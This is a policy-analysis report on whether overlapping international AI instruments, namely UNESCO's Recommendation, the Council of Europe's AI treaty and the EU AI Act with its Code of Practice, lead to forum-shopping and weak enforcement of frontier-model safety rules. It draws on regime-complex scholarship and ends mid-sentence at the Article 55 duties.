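# Regime complexes and frontier AI safety rules: do overlapping international instruments lead to forum-shopping, gaps and weak enforcement?

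## Regimes, frontier models and what enforcing a safety standard involves

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) come from several bodies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has since drawn up a treaty, and the European Union (EU) has passed a law, the AI Act. No body has authority over all three to decide which text prevails. Scholars of international relations call such an arrangement a regime complex. A familiar worry is that governments and companies may choose the institution with the weakest requirements, so that nobody enforces the stricter rules. This worry is greatest for safety rules on the most capable AI models, which a handful of companies build and sell across borders.

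### What a regime is

An international regime is a set of agreed principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures by which states govern one subject. This wording goes back to Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982). Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general standards of behaviour, stated as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the customary ways of making and carrying out joint decisions.

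Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, does not count restraint based on short-term interests as a regime. In the Korean War, for example, the belligerents observed limits such as not bombing sanctuaries, but their behaviour changed when their interests did. Krasner also distinguishes the end of a regime from its weakening. Spies who work under diplomatic cover and governments that bug embassies break the rules on diplomacy, but they do so in secret, which leaves the underlying norm in place. The regime still weakens, because practice has drifted away from the rules. A safety rule that everyone endorsed but nobody enforced would be weakened in the same way.

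Susan Strange, whose dissent Krasner reports, did not accept that regimes affect what states do. She held that power and interest drive state behavior, and that international arrangements give way as soon as either shifts. If she was right, the number of overlapping institutions explains little about enforcement, because a powerful state would set aside three institutions as readily as one.

### Legal force, and the missing ranking

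The texts that make up a regime differ in what they require. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, for instance by ratifying it. Companies are not parties to such treaties, so a treaty duty normally binds an AI developer only when a government passes or applies its own law.

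A recommendation is weaker because it is soft law, the term for agreed texts, such as declarations, that create no binding legal duty. Governments may still feel some pressure to follow one. *UNESCO instruments*, from the advocacy group Right to Education, describes UNESCO's recommendations on education as non-binding but says states are "politically and morally obliged" to implement them.

A regulation is the type of EU law that applies most directly within member states. Article 288 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (European Union, 2012) makes a regulation binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states, so national parliaments don't have to turn it into domestic law first. The AI Act is a regulation and imposes duties directly on companies.

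Inside a country, a constitution outranks a statute, and a high court can settle which of two laws applies. International law has little hierarchy of this kind, with few settled rules about which institution or text prevails when two conflict. *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a report by a study group of legal experts at the UN's International Law Commission, concludes that the main sources of international law (treaties, custom and general principles) do not rank above one another. It recognises two exceptions. A few basic prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery, override everything else, and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other agreements. Neither exception has much bearing on how a company tests an AI model, unless the UN Security Council issues a binding decision on the subject.

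The newer of two treaties also does not automatically take priority when they come from different fields. A state that has joined both must keep its promises to the other parties to each, and if it cannot, it risks being held responsible for breaking one. States can avoid the problem by including a clause that settles which treaty takes priority, and the Commission urged them to do so.

The Commission dealt only with rules and left the ranking of institutions to the institutions themselves. In *Fragmentation of International Law*, Koskenniemi and Leino made the broader claim that international law "has always lacked a clear normative and institutional hierarchy". On their account, what has changed is that new institutions use international law to advance interests that the traditional law neglected.

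### The first regime complex: seeds and genes

The idea of a regime complex took shape in a study of plants. In 2004 Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, traced how governments had come to treat seeds and plant genes as property. For most of history anyone could take a cutting or a handful of seed and breed from it. Commercial seed companies began to press for ownership rights in the 1920s, and the pressure grew much stronger after genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s. Developing countries, where many of the useful wild plants grow, wanted a share of the proceeds. By the 1990s five bodies or agreements covered the matter:

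- UPOV, a convention of 1961, gives plant breeders a form of intellectual property in the varieties they develop.
- The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, was home to a non-binding undertaking of 1983 that declared all plant genetic resources a common heritage of mankind.
- CGIAR, a network of crop research centres, keeps large gene banks and ran them on the principle of open access.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 obliges governments to work towards fair sharing of the benefits with the countries that supply genetic resources.
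- TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires members to protect new plant varieties through patents or a special system of their own.

One seed could fall under several of these, and governments had never agreed which took precedence. Raustiala and Victor defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one issue. They noted that the WTO may carry more political weight than the biodiversity convention, but neither has legal priority over the other.

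Governments engaged in forum-shopping, which means choosing, among the institutions that could deal with a matter, the one they expect to give them the best result. Developing countries took their claim to the FAO, which they dominated. The United States sought stronger intellectual property rights in trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. A single government could also take inconsistent positions in different negotiations. Environment ministries negotiated the biodiversity convention and trade ministries negotiated TRIPS, and the two agreements' rules partly undercut each other even though their members were broadly the same.

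When negotiators could not agree, they often chose wording broad enough for everyone and put off the details. For example, the review of the TRIPS clause on plants was due in 1998 but had barely begun by the end of 2003. At other times, states deliberately wrote a conflicting rule to force a renegotiation elsewhere, a tactic Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency.

Property rights over plants grew stronger, rather than weaker, because the United States had picked the forum with a powerful system for settling disputes. The FAO and the biodiversity convention had equal standing in law but little effect on how genetic material moved. The new property claims clashed with open access to the gene banks, and governments spent about a decade trying out fixes. They then repaired some of the damage by agreeing on a new FAO treaty, which placed 35 food crops and 29 feed crops in a shared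 pool.

Raustiala and Victor offered their account as a set of conjectures and tested them on one unusually intricate case, so it is better evidence of what can happen in a regime complex than of what usually happens. Their case also differs from AI safety because the strongest players in the dispute over plants wanted a strict property rule that earned their companies money, whereas a strict safety rule mostly costs the companies that must obey it.

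Victor and Keohane (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, later applied the idea of a regime complex to climate policy, which they described as "a loosely coupled set of specific regimes". Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to AI. They drew on a Council of Europe inventory that attributes 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities, and they found no central institution among them. They also raised the possibility of a race to the bottom, in which institutions or jurisdictions successively weaken their rules as they compete for members or business. A state that regulates AI lightly may gain an edge in developing it, which gives its rivals a reason to relax their own rules.

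### Frontier models and what safety standards ask

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse, whereas older systems each did one job. As more capable models are released, an older model can stop counting as a frontier model even if it hasn't changed.

Regulators need a firmer category, and the EU uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", a legal class for the most capable models that carries extra safety duties under the AI Act. The European Commission expects these duties to apply to only a few providers. In July 2025 it published a voluntary Code of Practice that model providers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers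 to test and secure their models. The code is therefore a useful guide to what a frontier safety standard contains, though developers that do not sign it must show compliance with the Act in some other way.

Risk assessment comes first, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes it as a multi-step process that includes evaluating the model throughout its life. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

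Some of this work has to happen before release. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, signatories must report a model's risks and the measures against them to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also describes a duty to set acceptable levels of risk before deployment. The developer, and anyone checking on it, can then compare the finished model with those levels.

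A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the code separately calls for protection against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout the model's life, covering physical infrastructure as well as software.

If something still goes wrong, the provider has to report it. BCLP gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

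### Five steps of enforcement

Writing such a standard down does not enforce it. Enforcement takes five steps, and a standard can fail at any of them.

1. A duty applies to the actor. A state outside a treaty owes nothing under it, and a recommendation creates no legal duty for anyone.
2. Somebody detects the breach. Much of the evidence about a frontier model sits with its developer, which runs tests and writes the risk report. An outside body may learn of a failure only if the developer discloses it.
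3. A competent body decides that a breach has occurred. National courts do this every day, but Raustiala and Victor point out that few international regimes have a court to fill gaps in their rules. For general-purpose models the EU has the AI Office. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gave the start of its enforcement powers as 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.
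4. The breach brings a sanction, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a product. The general law of treaties supplies only a blunt one: after a serious breach by one state, the other parties may unanimously suspend the treaty in whole or in part. For a safety treaty this remedy works backwards, since it loosens the safety duty further.
5. The actor changes its conduct. A company that treats a fine as a cost of business and carries on has paid for breaking the rule without starting to obey it. Timing matters too. Once a copy of a model's weights is public, better conduct afterwards does not bring it back.

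The worry about regime complexes is a chain of claims. No hierarchy exists among the institutions, so governments and companies choose the forum that suits them. Their choices weaken the rules, and there are also gaps, meaning acts, actors or risks to which no instrument in force applies. Weak or missing rules then go unenforced. A gap stops enforcement at the first enforcement step, while a weak rule may reach the third or fourth and fail there because there is no competent body or no sanction.

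Each of these links could fail to hold. The plant case supports the first, since governments did choose their forums, but it counts against the second, because the most consequential choice produced a stricter rule. A company that must obey several sets of rules at once gains little if one of them is lenient. And a strict rule with no competing rule can still go unenforced if the regulator has too few inspectors.

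Lawyers already disagreed about overlap in international law when the International Law Commission took up the subject. Some commentators saw forum-shopping and a loss of legal security, while others saw a technical side effect of the growth of international law that better coordination could control. For frontier AI, the question is whether safety rules go unenforced because institutions overlap, or whether the rules would fail at the same steps if a single institution had written them.

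## What Keohane and Victor claimed about regime complexes

Keohane and Victor asked why two decades of climate diplomacy had not produced one strong treaty system, and how much that mattered. They circulated a draft in early 2010, soon after the Copenhagen climate conference, and published a revised article in 2011. They concluded that the regime complex for climate would probably last, and that it could have advantages over any single regime that governments were likely to accept. This is a more favorable view of overlap than the concern that overlapping AI rules lead to forum-shopping, gaps and weak enforcement.

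### The continuum

Keohane and Victor place international institutions on a line between two extremes. One extreme is a fully integrated institution that regulates through comprehensive, hierarchical rules, and the other is a fragmented set of institutions with no core and few or no links. Between them are nested regimes, which have a core and a partial hierarchy, and regime complexes, which have neither but whose parts are still linked. Institutions without a hierarchy therefore form a regime complex only if they are connected. If the UNESCO, Council of Europe and EU texts on AI were unconnected, they would be at the fragmented extreme.

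Keohane and Victor expect a single regime to form when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a broad subject. World trade came close to this for decades under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. Membership brought large benefits that extended readily to all members, so governments had good reason to invest in one system.

Climate policy looked different. Almost every country belongs to the UN's framework convention on climate change, and the designers of its Kyoto Protocol hoped for a comprehensive regime. But Kyoto placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. By 2010 much climate activity had moved elsewhere. The G20, a group of large economies, had agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank was organising a fund to slow deforestation while UN talks on deforestation had stalled,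 and California had adopted its own limits on emissions. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had done much more than Kyoto to limit warming gases.

### Why no single regime emerged

The functional explanation is that "climate change" covers several problems that call for different institutions. A safe atmosphere is a common-pool resource, meaning that people can't easily be excluded from it and using it degrades it. A country benefits from its neighbours' emission cuts even if it makes none, so each has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Some reluctant countries want payment before they cooperate. Schemes to reflect sunlight away from the Earth raise the opposite problem, because one government might go ahead alone and the others would need a way to stop it.

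The strategic explanation, which Victor and Keohane renamed "interest-based" in the 2011 article, is that states with similar interests form small clubs, keep the benefits among themselves and see little point in the concessions that a universal agreement would require. These states also have reasons to avoid complete fragmentation. For example, states that want deep emission cuts have to compensate reluctant competitors, and private carbon markets can raise far more money for this than government transfers, so these states tie the payments to the emission rules, which links the two regimes.

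The organisational explanation is that some governments took up climate policy earlier than others and built institutions to suit themselves, which were hard to rebuild later. The EU had arranged its domestic policy around Kyoto's binding targets and timetables, while the United States favoured another approach, and a parallel agreement was easier than reopening Kyoto.

None of this requires that governments were trying to avoid a strict rule, though some may have been. After abandoning Kyoto, the United States under George W. Bush founded the Asia Pacific Partnership, a club of six countries that cooperated on low-carbon technology. None of its members had accepted strict Kyoto targets. The club achieved little, partly because hostility to climate policy within the Bush administration made its promised benefits hard to believe. It is a reasonable example of a government choosing a softer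 forum, but the United States had already left the stricter one.

### Flexibility and adaptability

Keohane and Victor claim that a regime complex has two advantages. The first is flexibility across issues, which means that rules can differ from one problem or group of states to another. For example, each state might list the climate measures it intends to take, much as countries negotiate individual terms when they join the WTO. The second is adaptability over time, which means that the parts can change at different speeds. Where nobody knows the best approach, governments can try several and keep those that work.

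They contrast this with the rigidity of a single institution, which they call a monopoly. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to join the countries with Kyoto targets so that it could trade in carbon markets, but the procedures kept it out. The framework convention went for years without formal voting rules because adopting them required unanimity, and oil exporters refused.

Later events fit part of the argument. *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (Sabel and Victor, 2016) describes how the Paris climate conference took a bottom-up approach to commitments after years of failed attempts at integrated, top-down agreements. This supports the prediction about the form climate cooperation would take, but it doesn't settle whether the looser form cuts more emissions. Victor also helped make the original prediction.

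### What they wrote about forum-shopping

The 2010 draft discusses the choice of forums in two short passages. In the first, Victor and Keohane write that the existence of several forums "frequently leads to forum-shifting", which means moving an agenda to another institution, leaving an institution, or pursuing the same agenda in several at once. Here they make a claim about how governments behave, without judging the result.

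In the second passage, Keohane and Victor list what can go wrong. Conflicting parts may produce gridlock instead of innovation, the lack of hierarchy can create points where someone can block progress, and forum-shopping "could in principle" lead to a race to the bottom. They accept that defenders of a single regime are often right to raise these dangers. But they give no example of such a race and do not argue that overlap must leave rules unenforced. The published article is, if anything, milder than the draft. Its opening describes the parts of the climate complex as usually reinforcing one another, where the draft had "sometimes", and its abstract does not mention forum-shopping.

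Their clearest example of falling standards comes from within the UN's monopoly. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism gave investors credits for funding emission cuts in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. Reform was hard because UN decision-making was so political, and the pressure was for more credits rather than better ones.

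Victor and Keohane proposed more competition as the remedy. Governments that cared about quality could write stricter rules for credits and open their carbon markets only to countries whose rules were at least as strict. They could also make buyers liable for worthless credits, which would give buyers a reason to check them. A country that wanted to sell would then have to raise its standards. Victor and Keohane had no record of this working. Their closest evidence was an early World Bank fund whose projects probably improved the quality of later ones, but by passing on experience rather than through competition.

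Checking compliance and settling disputes matter most when commitments are deep, and Keohane and Victor think these functions have to be built into the specific agreements that contain the commitments. The framework convention was too broad and inflexible for that. If they are right, a set of AI rules could work without a central enforcer, but the instrument containing the safety duties would need its own.

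### Six criteria, and Kyoto's low marks

Regime complexes do not automatically have these advantages, so Keohane and Victor offer six criteria for telling a good complex from a bad one. They find that the climate complex of 1997 to 2008, which Kyoto's institutions dominated, does poorly on all six.

| Criterion | What it requires | Kyoto's weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Some economic competitors had no binding limits, which gave others less reason to accept them |
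| Accountability | Some actors have the right to hold others to standards, judge their conduct and impose sanctions | Many states had no binding rules to answer for |
| Effectiveness | The rules suit the problem, and compliance is reasonable | No credible compliance mechanisms |
| Determinacy | Anyone can readily find out what the rules require | No compulsory system for settling disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would destroy the arrangement or change it fundamentally | The United States was dissatisfied, and other rich countries might follow |
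| Epistemic quality | The rules match scientific knowledge, managers are accountable, and both the rules and the terms of accountability can change | The rules had little effect on world emissions and were hard to revise |

These marks are the judgement of two informed scholars, who used no numerical scale and did not say how to weigh the criteria against each other. The lack of weights matters for enforcement because a complex can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, several AI texts that all repeated the same principle would be coherent, yet there might be nobody with the power to judge or punish a breach. The criteria of accountability and effectiveness bear most directly on the five enforcement steps.

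Many of the defects lay in the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that came closest to being a comprehensive regime, so overlap cannot explain all of them. But the complex scored badly throughout, so it is little evidence that regime complexes work. In a summary for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, Victor and Keohane conceded that the existing arrangements did not meet their criteria and offered ways to improve them.

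### Four situations in which cooperation can hold

In a common-pool problem, everyone has a reason to let others do the work. Victor and Keohane describe four situations in which the incentives change enough for cooperation to hold.

A first-mover advantage exists when whoever acts first can keep a large share of the gains. A company that develops a profitable clean technology doesn't need a treaty to start, although it may need secure patents. Co-benefits exist when the desired behaviour also benefits whoever adopts it in some other way. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, were often cheaper than the originals. Most European countries that exported acid rain were also the largest source of their own pollution, so cutting emissions cleaned their own air. Neither situation depends on a strong enforcement body.

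Exclusion from benefits depends on power. The main example is MARPOL, the 1973 international convention on pollution from ships. Once MARPOL and a 1978 protocol were in place, compliance with the rules on oil pollution rose sharply, because the leading members could bar ships that broke the rules from major ports, where shipowners needed to unload. For this to work, the excluding states must control something valuable, and refusing access must do them little harm. Victor and Keohane warn that exclusion can also breed resentment and resistance.

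They suggest that tariffs could do the same job for climate policy, by taxing imports from countries that do little to cut emissions. They think only a regime complex would allow such tariffs, because developing countries would veto them in any universal climate treaty. In this case, the lack of a single authority would strengthen enforcement. The tariffs would still have to satisfy WTO rules, including the ban on disguised protectionism.

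Small-group reciprocity works when a few identifiable players can watch one another and respond to a breach in kind. Under the North Pacific fur seal treaty, a small number of countries found it fairly easy to monitor and enforce the rules while keeping others out. Reciprocity works better when the players move in small steps, each conditional on what their partners did last. Arms control and trade talks have worked this way, but Victor and Keohane found very few examples in climate policy.

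MARPOL and the seal treaty are good evidence that rules with the right incentives can hold without a world government. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because each is a specific agreement and the authors attribute its success to its own incentives rather than to the institutions around it.

### Feasible regimes and ideal ones

Keohane and Victor write that a comprehensive regime would be more effective than a regime complex in an ideal world. They compare regime complexes with the single regimes that governments might actually agree to, using the Kyoto Protocol as their example. In a lecture at the London School of Economics in November 2010, Keohane more bluntly advised his audience to "make the best of a bad situation".

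This is a sensible way to compare institutions, but it makes the argument hard to refute. If a regime complex performs badly, its defenders can always reply that the alternative would have been worse or would never have existed. A critic then has to show that governments would accept a stronger single regime, which is hard to do in advance.

Keohane and Victor became less optimistic as they revised their paper. In July 2010 they wrote that narrower climate institutions were "already thriving". By 2011 they had changed this to "experiments abound" and added that there was "little reason for optimism" about cutting emissions fast enough to meet goals such as limiting warming to two degrees. They attributed this to political constraints at home and abroad, and did not list overlap among institutions as a cause.

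### Writers who put strategy at the centre

Forum-shopping is more prominent in Raustiala and Victor's earlier work on plants than in the climate paper, which mentions it only as a caveat. It was one of four things they expected to find in any regime complex, and they thought its extent would depend on barriers to entry, membership and the links among issues. They also expected existing agreements to constrain new ones, and this became the organisational explanation in the climate paper.

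Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) introduced a set of essays on how overlap between institutions changes political behaviour. They use the term "chessboard politics" for actions in one institution that change the situation in others. A government may shop among institutions for a favourable decision on one matter. It may also try to reshape the whole system of rules, which Alter and Meunier call regime-shifting, or use strategic inconsistency, as governments did over plant genes.

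One of Alter and Meunier's cases closely resembles the worry about AI. European governments set up separate forums on migration and used them to keep potential refugees from reaching their territory, which let them avoid duties under refugee law without changing its text. Other cases went the opposite way. In intellectual property, weaker states used parallel institutions to win exceptions for public health. Alter and Meunier draw no general conclusion about whether complexity helps or harms. They note that one contributor, Christina Davis, suspects real choices of forum are less common than scholars imagine.

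They add that complexity matters mainly where governments disagree about a problem or its solution, because governments that agree tidy up conflicting rules. Disagreement also makes complexity more likely, so weak rules and overlapping institutions can appear together because disagreement causes both. Showing that overlap weakens AI rules therefore requires ruling out this explanation.

Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that a single, well-defined regime can restrain powerful states. As institutions multiply, however, he thinks outcomes depend less on rules and more on power, for four reasons:

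- More institutions mean more sets of rules to choose from, and powerful states are better placed to create new ones and enforce those they like.
- A breach becomes harder to identify. When the United States and the EU disputed genetically modified food, the Americans relied on WTO rules that demand scientific proof of harm, and the Europeans on a biosafety protocol that favours precaution. Each could claim to be complying.
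- Conflicting legal claims weaken the sense of obligation and end in stalemate, which favours whoever has more power to impose sanctions.
- Complicated rules require lawyers and technical experts, whom small states can less easily afford.

Drezner then asks what makes it hard to switch forums, and calls this resistance "viscosity", a term from physics. He finds that a link to other issues or an institution's reputation can keep a great power from switching for a while, as happened in the WTO's 2001 declaration on medicines and patents, but he sees little viscosity in the long run.

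Drezner's point about identifying breaches is the strongest for this report, since a regulator cannot punish conduct that another valid rule appears to allow. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He describes how Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling and then struggled to enforce the ruling. The case shows how little a small state can do to a large one, but it happened inside a single institution with an unusually strong dispute settlement system. He also reports research by Emilie Hafner-Burton that found human rights clauses in American and European trade agreements had more effect than UN human rights treaties, so the standards gained force when powerful governments changed forums.

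Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Drezner compares a regime complex with a coherent single regime that works, while Victor and Keohane compare it with the single regime that governments would probably produce, so both sides could be right about the same institutions. Pratt (2018) argues in *Race to the Bottom?* that the effect of forum-shopping depends on whether institutions can substitute for one another, which offers a way to narrow the dispute.

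### Which premises hold for frontier AI

The case for a regime complex rests on uncertainty, diverse interests and a large number of separate problems. Frontier AI shares the uncertainty, as the EU Code of Practice's demand for state-of-the-art methods suggests, so adaptable rules are an advantage. But trying several approaches and keeping the best assumes that the failures are tolerable. A worthless carbon credit allows some extra emissions, whereas releasing a dangerous model's weights can't be undone. The argument for experimenting is therefore stronger for methods of testing models than for standards for releasing them.

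Countries' interests also diverge, because a country that is home to a frontier developer gains tax revenue and influence from it, while other countries share the risks and have less control. But the main players in frontier AI are a handful of companies and their governments, whereas climate policy has to change the habits of billions of people. Victor and Keohane thought a comprehensive climate regime was out of reach partly because so many governments and industries would have to agree. An agreement limited to frontier safety would need fewer of them, though it could still fail if one essential government refused.

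The premise about many separate problems is the one that applies least well to frontier AI safety. It fits AI policy as a whole, since discrimination, copyright and military use have little in common and involve different ministries. Frontier safety is narrower. Testing a model, protecting its weights and reporting accidents are different tasks, but they fall to the same few companies, and one instrument could cover them all, as the EU code largely does. The functional case for several institutions is therefore weaker.

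The draft's closest parallel to frontier AI may be its brief discussion of reflecting sunlight, where the danger is that one actor goes ahead alone. Victor and Keohane call this the analytic opposite of the emissions problem because institutions have to make action harder instead of easier. Their four situations, including MARPOL and the fur seals, are all part of their answer to the emissions problem, and they do not work out a comparable answer for reflecting sunlight.

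## What the UNESCO, Council of Europe and EU texts require and how they are linked

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three texts with duties written for the most capable models. It is also the only one currently binding, since UNESCO's Recommendation is voluntary and the Council of Europe's treaty has not entered into force. Whether the three form a regime complex in Keohane and Victor's sense also depends on how they connect and whether one outranks the others.

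### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the widest membership and the least legal force. The General Conference adopted it on 23 November 2021 and recommended that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* explained during the drafting that states do not ratify a recommendation. UNESCO invites them to apply it in the hope of influencing national laws and practices.

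The Recommendation addresses governments as both users and regulators of AI, and it offers guidance to companies, researchers and anyone else involved in an AI system's life cycle. UNESCO confined it to ethical questions within its own mandate, which centres on education, science, culture and communication. UNESCO also declined to fix a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. The text has no category for highly capable or general-purpose models, as states adopted it a year before the release of ChatGPT.

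Some paragraphs of the UNESCO Recommendation bear on frontier safety. It says that risks should be assessed and harm prevented where AI might harm people, society or the environment, and that humans should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. It also says that governments and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can determine whether a system complies, but it does not supply those standards itself.

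The UNESCO Recommendation's main tool is the ethical impact assessment, which identifies an AI system's benefits and risks and sets out how to prevent or monitor harm. Under it, governments should introduce these assessments, particularly for public authorities, and include outside review. Developers should broadly test any system that may threaten human rights before releasing it. The assessments cover impacts ranging from labour rights to the environment, but the text doesn't specify a test result or capability level at which a developer should withhold a model.

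UNESCO also promised a readiness assessment to help interested governments find out how well prepared they are in law, technology, education and other areas. In a later submission to a UN commission, UNESCO listed this assessment among its tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. A good result may mean that a country has the laws and skills to regulate AI, but the assessment does not measure the safety of any particular model.

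Under the UNESCO Recommendation, governments monitor their own policies in line with their own conditions and constitutions, and "may wish to consider" mechanisms such as ethics commissions and observatories. UNESCO's then director-general, Audrey Azoulay, announced that the organisation would ask its 193 member states to report regularly on their progress, according to a press text in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*. The Recommendation's chapter on monitoring sets no interval for these reports and gives UNESCO no power to inspect a developer or penalise a government. The Recommendation does call on governments to create strong enforcement mechanisms of their own.

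One paragraph addresses the worry about forum-shopping by saying that developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export or use their systems in countries without any. A company that followed this advice would gain nothing by moving to a laxer market, but the companies most likely to move are also the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

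The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. All 46 member states negotiated it with 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan (De La Feld, *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*, 2024). Each party must adopt or maintain laws or other measures that keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

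Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention comes closest to a frontier safety standard. It requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must consider the severity and likelihood of harm, apply repeatedly throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

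On paper this process resembles the one in the EU's Code of Practice, but the Convention measures risk by its effect on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten the right to life, so a government could deal with it under Article 16. However, the article does not name that danger, specify a test for it or set a level of protection for a model's weights. Article 12, on reliability, mentions security only as something a party's measures "could include". Two governments could therefore both comply even if one regulated frontier developers closely and the other barely regulated them.

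The treaty also treats public bodies and companies differently. Under Article 3, each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must address the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the Convention's main principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Negotiators bargained over this option at length. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. Because private companies build nearly all frontier models, this choice determines much of what the treaty would mean for those models. A party can change its declaration at any time, but the treaty forbids it to use the option to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

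The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion could cover much of a frontier developer's work before release.

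Each party must set up or designate an independent oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources. Governments also meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss problems, exchange information and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports cover what governments have done about public and private AI activities, so they may show whether a country has a working regulator, but the treaty does not require test results for any model.

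If one party accuses another of a breach, the two must seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means, and the Conference can help. The treaty creates no court and no fines. The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, but not of a state that has only broken the AI treaty. Any party can withdraw by giving a little over three months' notice. Enforcement therefore depends on the national oversight bodies. If a government sets up a weak one, other governments can complain or recommend improvements.

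### One ratification out of the five needed

By 23 October 2026, 21 parties had signed the Convention and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The European Parliament's resolution *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave consent to the EU's joining on 11 March, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 during a ministerial session in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

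The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts only towards the total of five, because it is not a member of the Council. Four more ratifications are needed. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four governments had ratified on 24 October, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

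Some websites have reported otherwise. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch register shows only signatures for the United Kingdom and Norway and does not list France as a separate signatory.

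The remaining requirement is modest. Fifteen of the signatories belong to the Council of Europe, and four of them, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, could bring the treaty into force by themselves. It would then bind them and the EU but not the United States, where several of the leading frontier developers are based. Until a signatory ratifies, general treaty law requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

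### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special arrangements for models already on the market by then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to make it easier to implement.

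The category of general-purpose AI model with systemic risk survived those amendments. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the category if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

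The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach this threshold. Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, since better training methods can produce a strong model with less of it. The Commission can therefore give a model below the threshold the same classification, and it must update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

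The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require new legislation. Keohane and Victor hoped to find this kind of adaptability in a regime complex, but here it exists within a single law. Amending the Council of Europe's treaty, by contrast, requires every party's acceptance.

Article 53 contains the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises them as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. These duties help other companies and regulators to understand a model but do not require it to be safe. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission and meet the four duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

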